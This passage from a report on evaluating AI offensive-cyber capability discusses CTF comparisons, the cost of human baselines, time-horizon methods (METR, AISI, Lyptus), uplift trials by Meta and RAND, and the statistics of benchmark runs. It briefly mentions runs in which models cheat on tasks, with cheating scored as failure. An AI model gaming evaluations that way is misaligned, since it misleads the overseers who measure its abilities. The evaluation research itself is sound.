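| PlaidCTF | Experts | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | Experts | 0 | Not given |

Claude placed in the top 3% at PicoCTF and solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither result alone shows how it compares with human hackers. PicoCTF is for schoolchildren, and about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. The percentile also depends on which teams are counted, as it did in AI vs Human, the contest Palisade used for crowdsourcing. Among the 6,533 PicoCTF teams that solved at least one challenge, Claude was in the top 5%.

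Claude also competed under different conditions from the human teams. At AI vs Human, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. In PicoCTF, staff sometimes passed information to Claude by hand. Claude also entered two network defence contests, coming 10th of 28 in the first and 6th of 9 in the second. In the first, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the second, Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

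Organisers can also choose an unequal comparison. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* emphasises that the AI teams collectively missed only one challenge, while the median human team solved far fewer. This compares the combined results of several AI teams with the result of one typical human team. About 14% of the human teams solved the challenge that every AI team missed, so people did better when the human teams' results are combined too.

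In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 17 new challenges from a 24-hour university contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96.32, enough for second place. However, it was the best of 12 configurations, and comparing only the best one with people favours the AI. Of the 41 contestants who joined the study, 17 had never entered such a competition and only 3 counted as experts. They could also use an AI assistant, so the result isn't a comparison with unaided people.

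This last problem now affects ordinary competitions. At a large Hack The Box event in 2026, AI agents had accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* cautions that this doesn't prove the agents caused the high placings. Even so, these teams' results are a poor human baseline, because the teams were not purely human. Counting declared accounts would also miss anyone who privately asked a chatbot for help.

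A leading Japanese competitor quoted in @IT's *「CTFはAIによって終わりました」 現役ハッカーが見た「人間の敗北」* claims that a team that would normally place about 20th won the qualifying round of Codegate, a South Korean hacking contest, by running many agents in parallel. However, 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant placed only 18th in the general division of the Codegate 2026 final. The competitor's account is second-hand, and the two rounds had different tasks and entrants, so neither result settles how good AI is. Still, a 2026 leaderboard is a poor human baseline unless the organisers banned AI and could enforce the ban. Results from older competitions are less likely to reflect AI help, but the solutions may be in models' training data.

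### The cost of a baseline for the 60 tasks

With 3 experts per task and an average of 3 hours per attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, the hypothetical study needs:

60 × 3 × 3 = 540 expert hours

The 540 hours of professional work would cost $108,000 at $200 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues paid for ten hours' work. At the $60 salary rate it would cost $32,400, but few professionals are likely to take short-term work at that rate. Recruitment, screening and supervision would add to either total. The 600 model runs cost about $6,000, so the human baseline could easily be the most expensive measurement in the study.

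Most of the cost comes from the hard tasks. If attempts take an average of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 hours at the four difficulty levels, the 15 hardest tasks use 315 of the 540 hours and the 15 easiest use 22.5. Dropping the easiest tasks would therefore save little. Dropping the hardest would save the most money but remove the tasks on which a strong model and a professional are most likely to differ.

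If an evaluator can collect only 60 attempts, assigning one expert to each of 60 tasks estimates the average success rate more precisely than assigning three experts to each of 20. Suppose professionals succeed in half of all attempts, and the success rates of individual tasks vary around that average with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Ignoring differences between experts, the standard error is about 6.5 points with 60 tasks and 8.5 with 20, because a smaller sample of tasks is more likely to be unusually easy or hard overall.

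A compromise is to have one expert attempt every task and two more attempt 12 of them, drawn at random from the 12 combinations of software type and difficulty. That takes 84 attempts and about 252 hours, or roughly $50,000 at $200 an hour. The repeated tasks show how much experts differ, and the other tasks keep the full range in the comparison.

Before seeing any model results, the evaluator should choose which tasks people will also attempt. If people attempted only tasks that B had failed, B would score zero on them and even weak professionals would look better. How hard a task is for a model is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for people, since Tang and colleagues found challenges that were hard for one and manageable for the other. If people attempt only some of the 60 tasks, the evaluator must compare their success rate with B's on those same tasks.

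If the evaluator lacks the resources for a useful baseline, then under McCaslin and colleagues' standard they should explain why and provide another point of comparison. Here that could be experts' estimates of how long each task would take, labelled as estimates. The evaluator would also have to drop the claim about how B compares with professionals.

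## Measuring task difficulty in expert hours

Timing professionals also makes results easier to interpret. A solve rate of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the 60 tasks, but most people have some idea of what a specialist can do in three hours. The evaluator METR therefore describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long experts take on the tasks it completes at a chosen success rate.

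### From expert times to a horizon

The evaluator first needs to know how long each task takes an expert. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If two experts need 2 hours and 4.5 hours, the result is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours. A third expert who gives up after 6 hours doesn't affect the result, so the times for hard tasks can be too short.

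The model then attempts every task, six times each in METR's case, and the evaluator records which runs succeed. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of expert time:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the expert time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls with each doubling of *t*. This is the Rasch model with expert time as the measure of difficulty. Fitting the model means finding the *h* and *k* that make the recorded successes and failures most likely.

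Suppose the fit gives a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The model should then solve about 77% of 45-minute tasks, 65% of 90-minute tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*t*₈₀ = *h* × 2^(−ln 4 / *k*)

With a slope of 0.6, the exponent is about −2.31, so the 80% horizon is 180 / 4.96, or about 36 minutes. With a slope of 1, it is about 69 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ almost twofold.

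The formula assumes that every doubling of expert time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of expert time but rose fairly evenly outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

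### AISI's trend on narrow tasks

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI applies the method to its "narrow" suite of self-contained security tasks. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It capped each run at 2.5 million tokens and mainly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

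The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check doesn't vary the tasks, which are the weaker part of the evidence. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for those six. Also, if security tasks have a flat stretch like the one Fithian found, models would have seemed to improve unusually fast while their horizons were passing through it. METR's data on software tasks give the estimate some support, because AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from them over the same period.

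### When a model solves everything

Even under the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run under the cap, and it solved the sixth in every run once AISI removed the cap. AISI could still estimate horizons for both models under the cap, but with large error bars at the upper end.

Suppose a model attempts six ten-hour tasks once each and solves them all, and assume a slope of 0.6. The chance of that result depends on the model's true 50% horizon:

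| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% |
| 40 hours | 21% |
| 160 hours | 59% |
| 640 hours | 85% |

On these results alone, a longer horizon always fits better, so no single estimate fits best. The results make a ten-hour horizon unlikely but set no upper limit. The slope is also hard to estimate, because the evaluator never sees where the model starts to fail. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and the institute says it couldn't calculate horizons for the latest models without the token cap. The cap keeps the trend measurable, but the resulting horizons understate what the newest models can do.

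METR has the same problem and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the limit. METR reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

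Adding tasks, the obvious remedy, also changes the estimates for models that have already been measured. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

METR's newest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), concerns AI research rather than security. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, though those longer times are estimates. At $200 an hour, measuring the time for one month-long task by having three experts each spend 160 hours on it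 would cost $96,000. METR also found that models were weaker where success required judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

### Lyptus Research and the token budget

The research firm Lyptus used METR's method on 291 offensive security tasks, with the help of ten professionals. The method estimates a model's 50% horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens per task, the horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and, according to *Import AI 452*, 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

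When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget to 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose to 10.5 hours. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated. A horizon reported without a token budget is therefore nearly as hard to interpret as one reported without a success rate.

However, the size of that jump is uncertain. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, explains that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, which gave it a second chance at those tasks while keeping its earlier successes. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task in one run has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in two, even with no extra tokens. Rerunning the same failures with the old budget would show how much of the gain was luck. The larger budget probably explains much of the gain, since AISI has also found large gains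 from extra tokens, but the 10.5-hour figure may be somewhat too high.

### Three ways to time a task

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), an earlier research note self-funded by a software engineer, found a far shorter 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Much of the difference may come from how the studies timed the tasks.

| Study | Source of expert times | Limit per run | Success rate | Recent doubling time |
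|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over a third measured, the rest estimated by experts | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 50% | 5.7 months |
| Peters | Fastest competition times, and AI-assisted estimates based on them | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | 50% | About 5 months |

Only one of Peters's five benchmarks, Cybench, had recorded human times, and these were the times of the fastest team on each task. Peters used them as reference points to estimate times for the other CTF tasks, with help from Claude Opus 4. If a typical expert takes three times as long as the fastest team, a task recorded as 6 minutes would take that expert 18, and the estimated horizon is three times too short. Peters accepted this as a possible reason his horizons were so much lower than METR's. He also gave each model only one attempt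 per task and few tool calls, and the limit on tool calls probably lowered the horizons further.

AISI's method is the most trustworthy for the tasks it measured, because a person completed them. For the others it relies on judgement, as Lyptus does. Lyptus's estimates should be better than Peters's because professionals calibrated them, although the ten professionals could share the same blind spots. Peters's method has another weakness if a language model helps estimate the times, because tasks that language models often fail may then get longer estimates, which would make the curve fit better than it should.

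These errors in expert times affect doubling times less than they affect horizons. If every expert time is too short by a factor of three, every model's horizon is too, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The error changes the trend only if it varies with task length, for example because the fastest team's lead is larger on hard tasks. The three studies' similar doubling times are therefore better evidence than any of their horizons, though they are not fully independent, because Lyptus's study includes all five of Peters's benchmarks.

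### Three hours of a professional's work

For several reasons, GPT-5.3-Codex's three-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do three hours of a professional's work.

A task rated at three hours usually takes that long for someone new to the system. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers because they start with little knowledge of the project. A professional who has maintained the same network for years might finish much sooner, so the model would replace less than three hours of that person's work. This matters less for an outside attacker, who is also new to the network.

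GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded only about half the time on tasks that take experts that long. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks that have mixed results, so an attacker with one particular target may fail however often they try.

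The tasks also have to resemble real work. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal and a program that checks the result, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of real research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Completion rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

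*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and calculates that extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. This is a serious objection to reading a horizon as a measure of real work, but part of the gap comes from the choice of 80%. If each of OpenAI's two time bands is represented by its midpoint, its success rates imply a slope of about 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. (Naam also adjusted for faulty instructions and tools, so the match with his figure is partly a coincidence.) Success on real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is only about an eighth of the 50% horizon. The same agents can finish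 nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and still be unreliable on a job that takes half an hour. These figures concern AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking.

Finally, three hours of a professional's work often consist of many shorter tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a tester who spends an afternoon checking 30 login pages is doing a six-minute task 30 times, and a model with a horizon far below three hours could do most of that work. The model may also need much less than an afternoon, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

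With 2 million tokens per task, GPT-5.3-Codex solves about half of the tasks that would take an expert about three hours, provided the tasks resemble Lyptus's.

### The case for time horizons

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger society, because its tasks are contrived and METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

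Defenders of this measure mostly concede that the numbers are rough. Peters says the purpose of horizon charts is "legibility". Policymakers can understand what it means for a model to sustain a six-minute attack half the time, and can then ask what would follow if the figure became an hour or a day. AISI adds that measured human times are more objective than other ways of grading difficulty. The common scale also allows one chart to include both GPT-2, from 2019, and Opus 4.6, although no single set of puzzles would suit both.

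Horizons also allow forecasts specific enough to be clearly wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Soon afterwards, Opus 4.6 raised the longest measured horizon from about five hours to about 12, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. A forecast of "large improvements in coding" could not have failed so clearly. Cotra works at METR, however, so she is not a neutral judge of the measure.

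These arguments are good reasons to use horizons to track progress over time. Witkin's objection still applies to claims about jobs or disasters, which need evidence from real work. Fithian's suggestion of publishing each horizon with plots showing how well expert time predicts AI difficulty is a sensible compromise.

Some questions about progress can be answered without expert times. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, from February, so the open model was about four months behind on those tasks.

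### Horizons for models A and B

In the hypothetical study, tasks at the four difficulty levels take experts an average of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 hours. Each model has 75 runs at each level. With cheating counted as failure, suppose A's 150 successes and B's 180 are distributed as follows.

| Average expert time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 58 of 75 | 63 of 75 |
| 1.5 hours | 42 of 75 | 51 of 75 |
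| 3 hours | 31 of 75 | 40 of 75 |
| 7 hours | 19 of 75 | 26 of 75 |

Both curves have a slope of about 0.6. A's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and B's is about 3.5, so B's lead of 10 points corresponds to 0.8 of a doubling in horizon. Both horizons are well within the range of task lengths. A's 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, which is shorter than the average task at the easiest level, so the evaluator should report it only as "probably under half an hour".

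The cheaper plan for the human baseline has only one expert attempt each of 48 tasks, so a task has no measured time if that expert fails. Leaving out these tasks would remove many of the hardest ones. The evaluator should instead use experts' estimates of how long they take, label these times as estimates, and recalculate both horizons without those tasks to see how much the estimates change the results.

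## Randomised trials of people with and without AI

A time horizon describes a model working alone, so B's longer horizon doesn't show how much B would help a beginner. To measure uplift, the evaluator needs human participants and must randomly choose which of them get AI.

Letting participants choose whether to use AI can produce an apparent uplift even if AI has no effect. Suppose 50 experienced volunteers each have a 50% chance of completing a task, with or without AI, and 50 beginners each have a 10% chance. If 40 of the experienced volunteers and 10 of the beginners choose the AI group, about 42% of that group will succeed, against 18% of the group without AI. NeuroGrid had this weakness because entrants chose their own group.

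Random assignment ensures that skill, motivation and unmeasured traits differ between the groups only by chance, which a statistical test can account for.

### The parts of a trial

**Eligibility and skill tiers.** Real attackers don't volunteer for experiments, so researchers recruit substitutes, such as students or security professionals, whose motives differ from those of criminals. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and several described this problem. Researchers can at least match the level of skill. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help with patching flaws, recruits freelance developers because it concerns people without formal security training. It excludes from the analysis anyone who fails both of its training exercises. If a trial has several skill tiers, researchers should randomise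 within each one, so that neither group gets most of the experts by chance. They should also randomise within levels of AI experience, since someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first.

Uplift depends on what the control group can use. A model that adds 20 points to the scores of people with no reference material might add only 5 for people with a search engine. In AISI's early work with the consultancy Trail of Bits, language models were faster than web searches but often gave users broadly the same information, according to Verdict's *AI can enhance capabilities of novice hackers, UK's AI Safety Institute finds*. A control group without AI is also becoming less realistic, because many search engines and programming tools now include it.

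**Training.** In a trial of AI on office tasks, AISI gave all 500 participants a short tutorial on the research platform and the tools available to them. A trial without training measures how much AI helps newcomers, while thorough training brings the result closer to what a determined attacker would get from AI after months of practice.

Researchers should choose the main outcome before the trial, because if they choose from ten outcomes afterwards, one may look impressive by chance. The time limit can also change how much uplift they measure. If AI only makes people faster, it may greatly increase the completion rate under a one-hour limit but not under a two-day limit. Participants know whether they have AI, which can change how hard they try, but the people who score their work don't need to know.

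**Keeping to the assigned condition.** People in the control group can easily use AI in secret. If a share *c* of them do and benefit as much as the AI group, the trial measures only (1 − *c*) times the true uplift. If *c* is 20%, a true uplift of 20 points would appear as 16. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. They also suggested removing violators from the data. This is riskier, because the people who cheat may be mostly those who are stuck, and removing them would make the control group look more skilled than it was. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, and a second analysis can estimate how much the violations changed the result.

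### Meta's study of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early cyber uplift study at Meta with 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time.

Each attack had four phases. The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second, a rise of 22%, while the experts completed 6% fewer with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). A *p*-value of 0.34 means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

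Wan and colleagues randomised which machine each person attacked first, but the hour with AI always came second, so the novices may have improved because they had just practised. Other factors could have made them do worse in the second hour. Some sessions ran into participants' meetings, and some people were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. The researchers acknowledge these problems and conclude that they can't attribute the changes to AI.

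In a crossover design, a random half of the participants work with AI first and then without it, and the rest do the reverse. *Helpful or Harmful?* uses this design and calculated in advance that it needed 60 valid participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Crossovers need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, but those who use AI first may remember what they learned from it when they work without it. This is a serious drawback in studies of hacking skills, so separate groups are usually safer.

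### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run a larger trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices or more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity, but all were below the level of expert attackers. Half had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty and covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours.

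On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift from AI was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, and the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

The novices' uplift was largest on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. That may be right, but later questions offer less room for uplift anyway, because people stuck on an early question never reach them.

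Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. If some weaker novices finished only because they had AI, but finished slowly, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was. Meta's analysis partly avoided this problem by tracking how many people had completed each phase over time, so those who never finished it still counted.

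Half of the roughly 78 people with AI (about 39) met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about 16) had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured help from models that sometimes refused, whereas Meta had given its participants an unmoderated model. An attacker with an unrestricted model might gain more than RAND's participants did. A third randomised group with the safeguards switched off would show how much more. Comparing the participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not show this, because people who ask bolder questions probably get more refusals and may also be better hackers.

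### What 157 people could reveal

A trial's power is the probability that it finds a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two groups of *n* people with completion rates near *p*, the smallest uplift that a trial can detect with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

Δ = 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

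RAND's summary doesn't give the size of each tier or the completion rates behind the two uplift figures, so we have to assume both. If the tiers were equal in size, each had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. At completion rates near 30%, Δ is 2.8 × √(0.42 / 39), or about 29 percentage points. The chance of a significant result in one tier would then be as follows.

| True uplift | Chance of a significant result |
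|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% |
| 10 points | 16% |
| 18 points | 41% |
| 29 points | 80% |
| 40 points | 97% |

If AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, a trial of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. If the tiers were unequal, such as 50 novices and 107 technical participants, the smallest detectable uplift would be about 36 points for novices and 25 for technical participants. Lower completion rates would make smaller gaps detectable.

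Such low power is common. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial that splits 110 people into two groups, with no tiers, can detect an uplift of about 24 points under the same assumptions.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the effect is zero, though it is often reported that way. A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Under the assumptions above, the interval for novices would run from about −2 to +38 points, which includes both no uplift and an uplift that would worry any government. For technical participants, the interval would run from about −15 to +25. The 13-point difference between the two tiers would have a margin of error of 29 points, so the trial offers little evidence that novices gain more than technical people.

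*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a null result from a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. With nearly equal groups, that is 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, which gives an interval of roughly −9 to +6 points for the difference. The trial therefore makes a 20-point uplift very unlikely, but it can't rule out a 6-point uplift, which would nearly double the completion rate.

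Almost nobody completed RAND's harder chains, so chatbots from 2025 did not make ordinary novices capable of these attacks within eight hours. This conclusion is stronger than the one supported by the easiest chain, and it doesn't depend on the control group. If none of 39 novices with AI had completed a chain, the true completion rate for such people would probably be below about 7%. A small increase in that rate could still cause harm on a large scale. If 100,000 people tried such an attack and AI raised their success rate from 1% to 3%, 2,000 more would succeed, and no trial with 157 people could detect the change.

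### The retest with Claude Code

In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues retested the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

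The retest used newer models, replaced the chatbots with an agent, and changed who did the work. In the trial, a person had to understand the advice, type the commands and decide what to try next, whereas the agent did all of this itself. Running the old models as agents on the same challenges would show how much the newer models contributed. Giving the new models to people as chatbots would show how much depended on who did the work.

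The retest measured capability. It had no novices, control group or random assignment, so it isn't a second trial. One run benefited from progress that another model had left on the target, so at least one of the times and costs may be too low.

Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these attacks are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code. This is plausible, and the evidence is much stronger than a quiz would provide, because the prompts needed no expertise. But the researchers knew the challenges were solvable and could recognise when a program had hung. A novice might give up at the first error message, word the request in a way that triggers a refusal, or never think of giving the whole job to an agent. A trial with novices would measure how often they fail in these ways.

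### When models change faster than trials finish

RAND published its results in May 2026, more than eight months after the trial began. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of security tasks that models could complete would have more than tripled in that time.

Models can also change during a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the team was still designing a cybersecurity study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the change affects everyone at once, the groups remain comparable, but the result describes a mixture of two versions. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the trial ends.

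An old trial is still useful if researchers keep its challenges private and intact, because they can test each new model on those challenges within days, without human participants. Sperisen and colleagues published their retest within a month of the trial's results. A large jump in the models' own results is a good reason to start a new trial, but a small jump is weaker evidence that uplift has stayed the same, because people also get better at using the same model.

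The new trial needs its own control group. People without AI in 2025 are a poor comparison for people with AI in 2027, since general skills and ordinary software will have changed. The trial also needs harder challenges, because if an agent can solve all of them alone, the trial mostly measures whether participants let the agent do the work. On challenges that agents can't finish alone, a trial can still show what a person adds, and the relevant comparison may then be the agent by itself. Tang and colleagues ran four autonomous agents on the same new challenges as their 41 human participants, which makes it possible to compare the two.

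Gradual product launches can provide evidence faster. If a developer can't give a security tool to every customer at once, it can choose the order at random and compare early customers with those still waiting. Sperisen and colleagues note that offensive tests leave out the uplift to defenders. This comparison can measure that uplift, though a developer couldn't run it with criminals.

### A trial for model B

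In the hypothetical study, B solved 51 of 75 runs (68%) on tasks that take experts an average of 1.5 hours. Suppose novices with only a search engine complete 20% of these tasks in eight hours. With B available as an agent, a share *h* of them hand over the whole task and succeed as often as B does alone, while the rest do no better than people without AI. The uplift is then:

U = *h* × (0.68 − 0.20)

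The uplift is about 34 points if 70% of novices hand the task over to the model, but about 10 points if only 20% do. These cases imply very different levels of danger, and the 600 model runs can't show which is right.

The evaluator needs about 36 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 50% with 80% power, with each person attempting one task drawn at random from that difficulty level. Some will drop out. In Meta's study, 62 of the 85 people scheduled for a session completed it. At that rate, the evaluator would have to schedule about 100 people to end up with 72.

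Testing whether B gives novices more uplift than A would require far more participants. If 50% succeed with one model and 60% with the other, detecting the difference takes nearly 400 people per group. The evaluator can reasonably use the 600 runs to compare A with B and reserve the human participants for comparing B with no AI.

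## How many tasks and runs are needed

Whether 600 runs are enough to compare A with B depends on how many different tasks they cover. Suppose the final runs give B a larger lead than the 10 points in earlier examples, with A succeeding in 120 of its 300 runs (40%) and B in 165 (55%). Repeating the study with new runs on newly drawn tasks would give somewhat different percentages. The standard error of a score is how far chance alone typically moves it from the true value. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

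### Runs, tasks, experts and set-ups

A model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 (total failure) to 0.679 (substantial completion) over three runs of the same task from the same starting state. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this error.

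Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against the practice because it can increase the variance between questions. For example, suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples. More runs would have averaged out the randomness that temperature zero removes, but they can't reduce the variance between questions.

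Variation between tasks causes error because the score depends on which 60 tasks were drawn. If the draw happened to favour flaws that B handles well, B's score would be too high. Reducing this error requires more tasks, because even a thousand runs per task would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

The same applies to the human baseline. If experts' success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of experts alone contributes a standard error of 15/√3, or 8.7 points, under the plan with three experts and 3.5 points under the plan with 18.

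Set-ups vary too, because some models work better with some scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank models. Their measure is the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.94. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. With unlimited tasks and *s* scaffolds, the highest possible reliability on one benchmark is:

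V(model) / (V(model) + V(model, scaffold) / *s*)

V(model) is the variance of lasting differences between models, and V(model, scaffold) is the variance of the advantages that particular scaffolds give particular models. If the two variances are equal, the maximum reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of scaffold effects are rough. The hypothetical study avoids the problem by limiting its claim to one scaffold.

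### Standard errors for A and B

Five runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so they provide less information than five runs of different tasks. The evaluator should therefore average B's five runs of each task and treat the 60 averages as the data. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard error of B's score is 0.42/√60, or 5.4 points. Treating all 300 runs as independent would underestimate the standard error as √(0.55 × 0.45 / 300), or 2.9 points.

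The smaller figure is wrong even for someone who cares only about these 60 tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, only variation between runs matters. Let V be the variance of B's true success rate between tasks and W the average variance between runs at one task. Then:

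- for single runs, V + W = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248
- for averages of five runs, V + W/5 = 0.42² = 0.176

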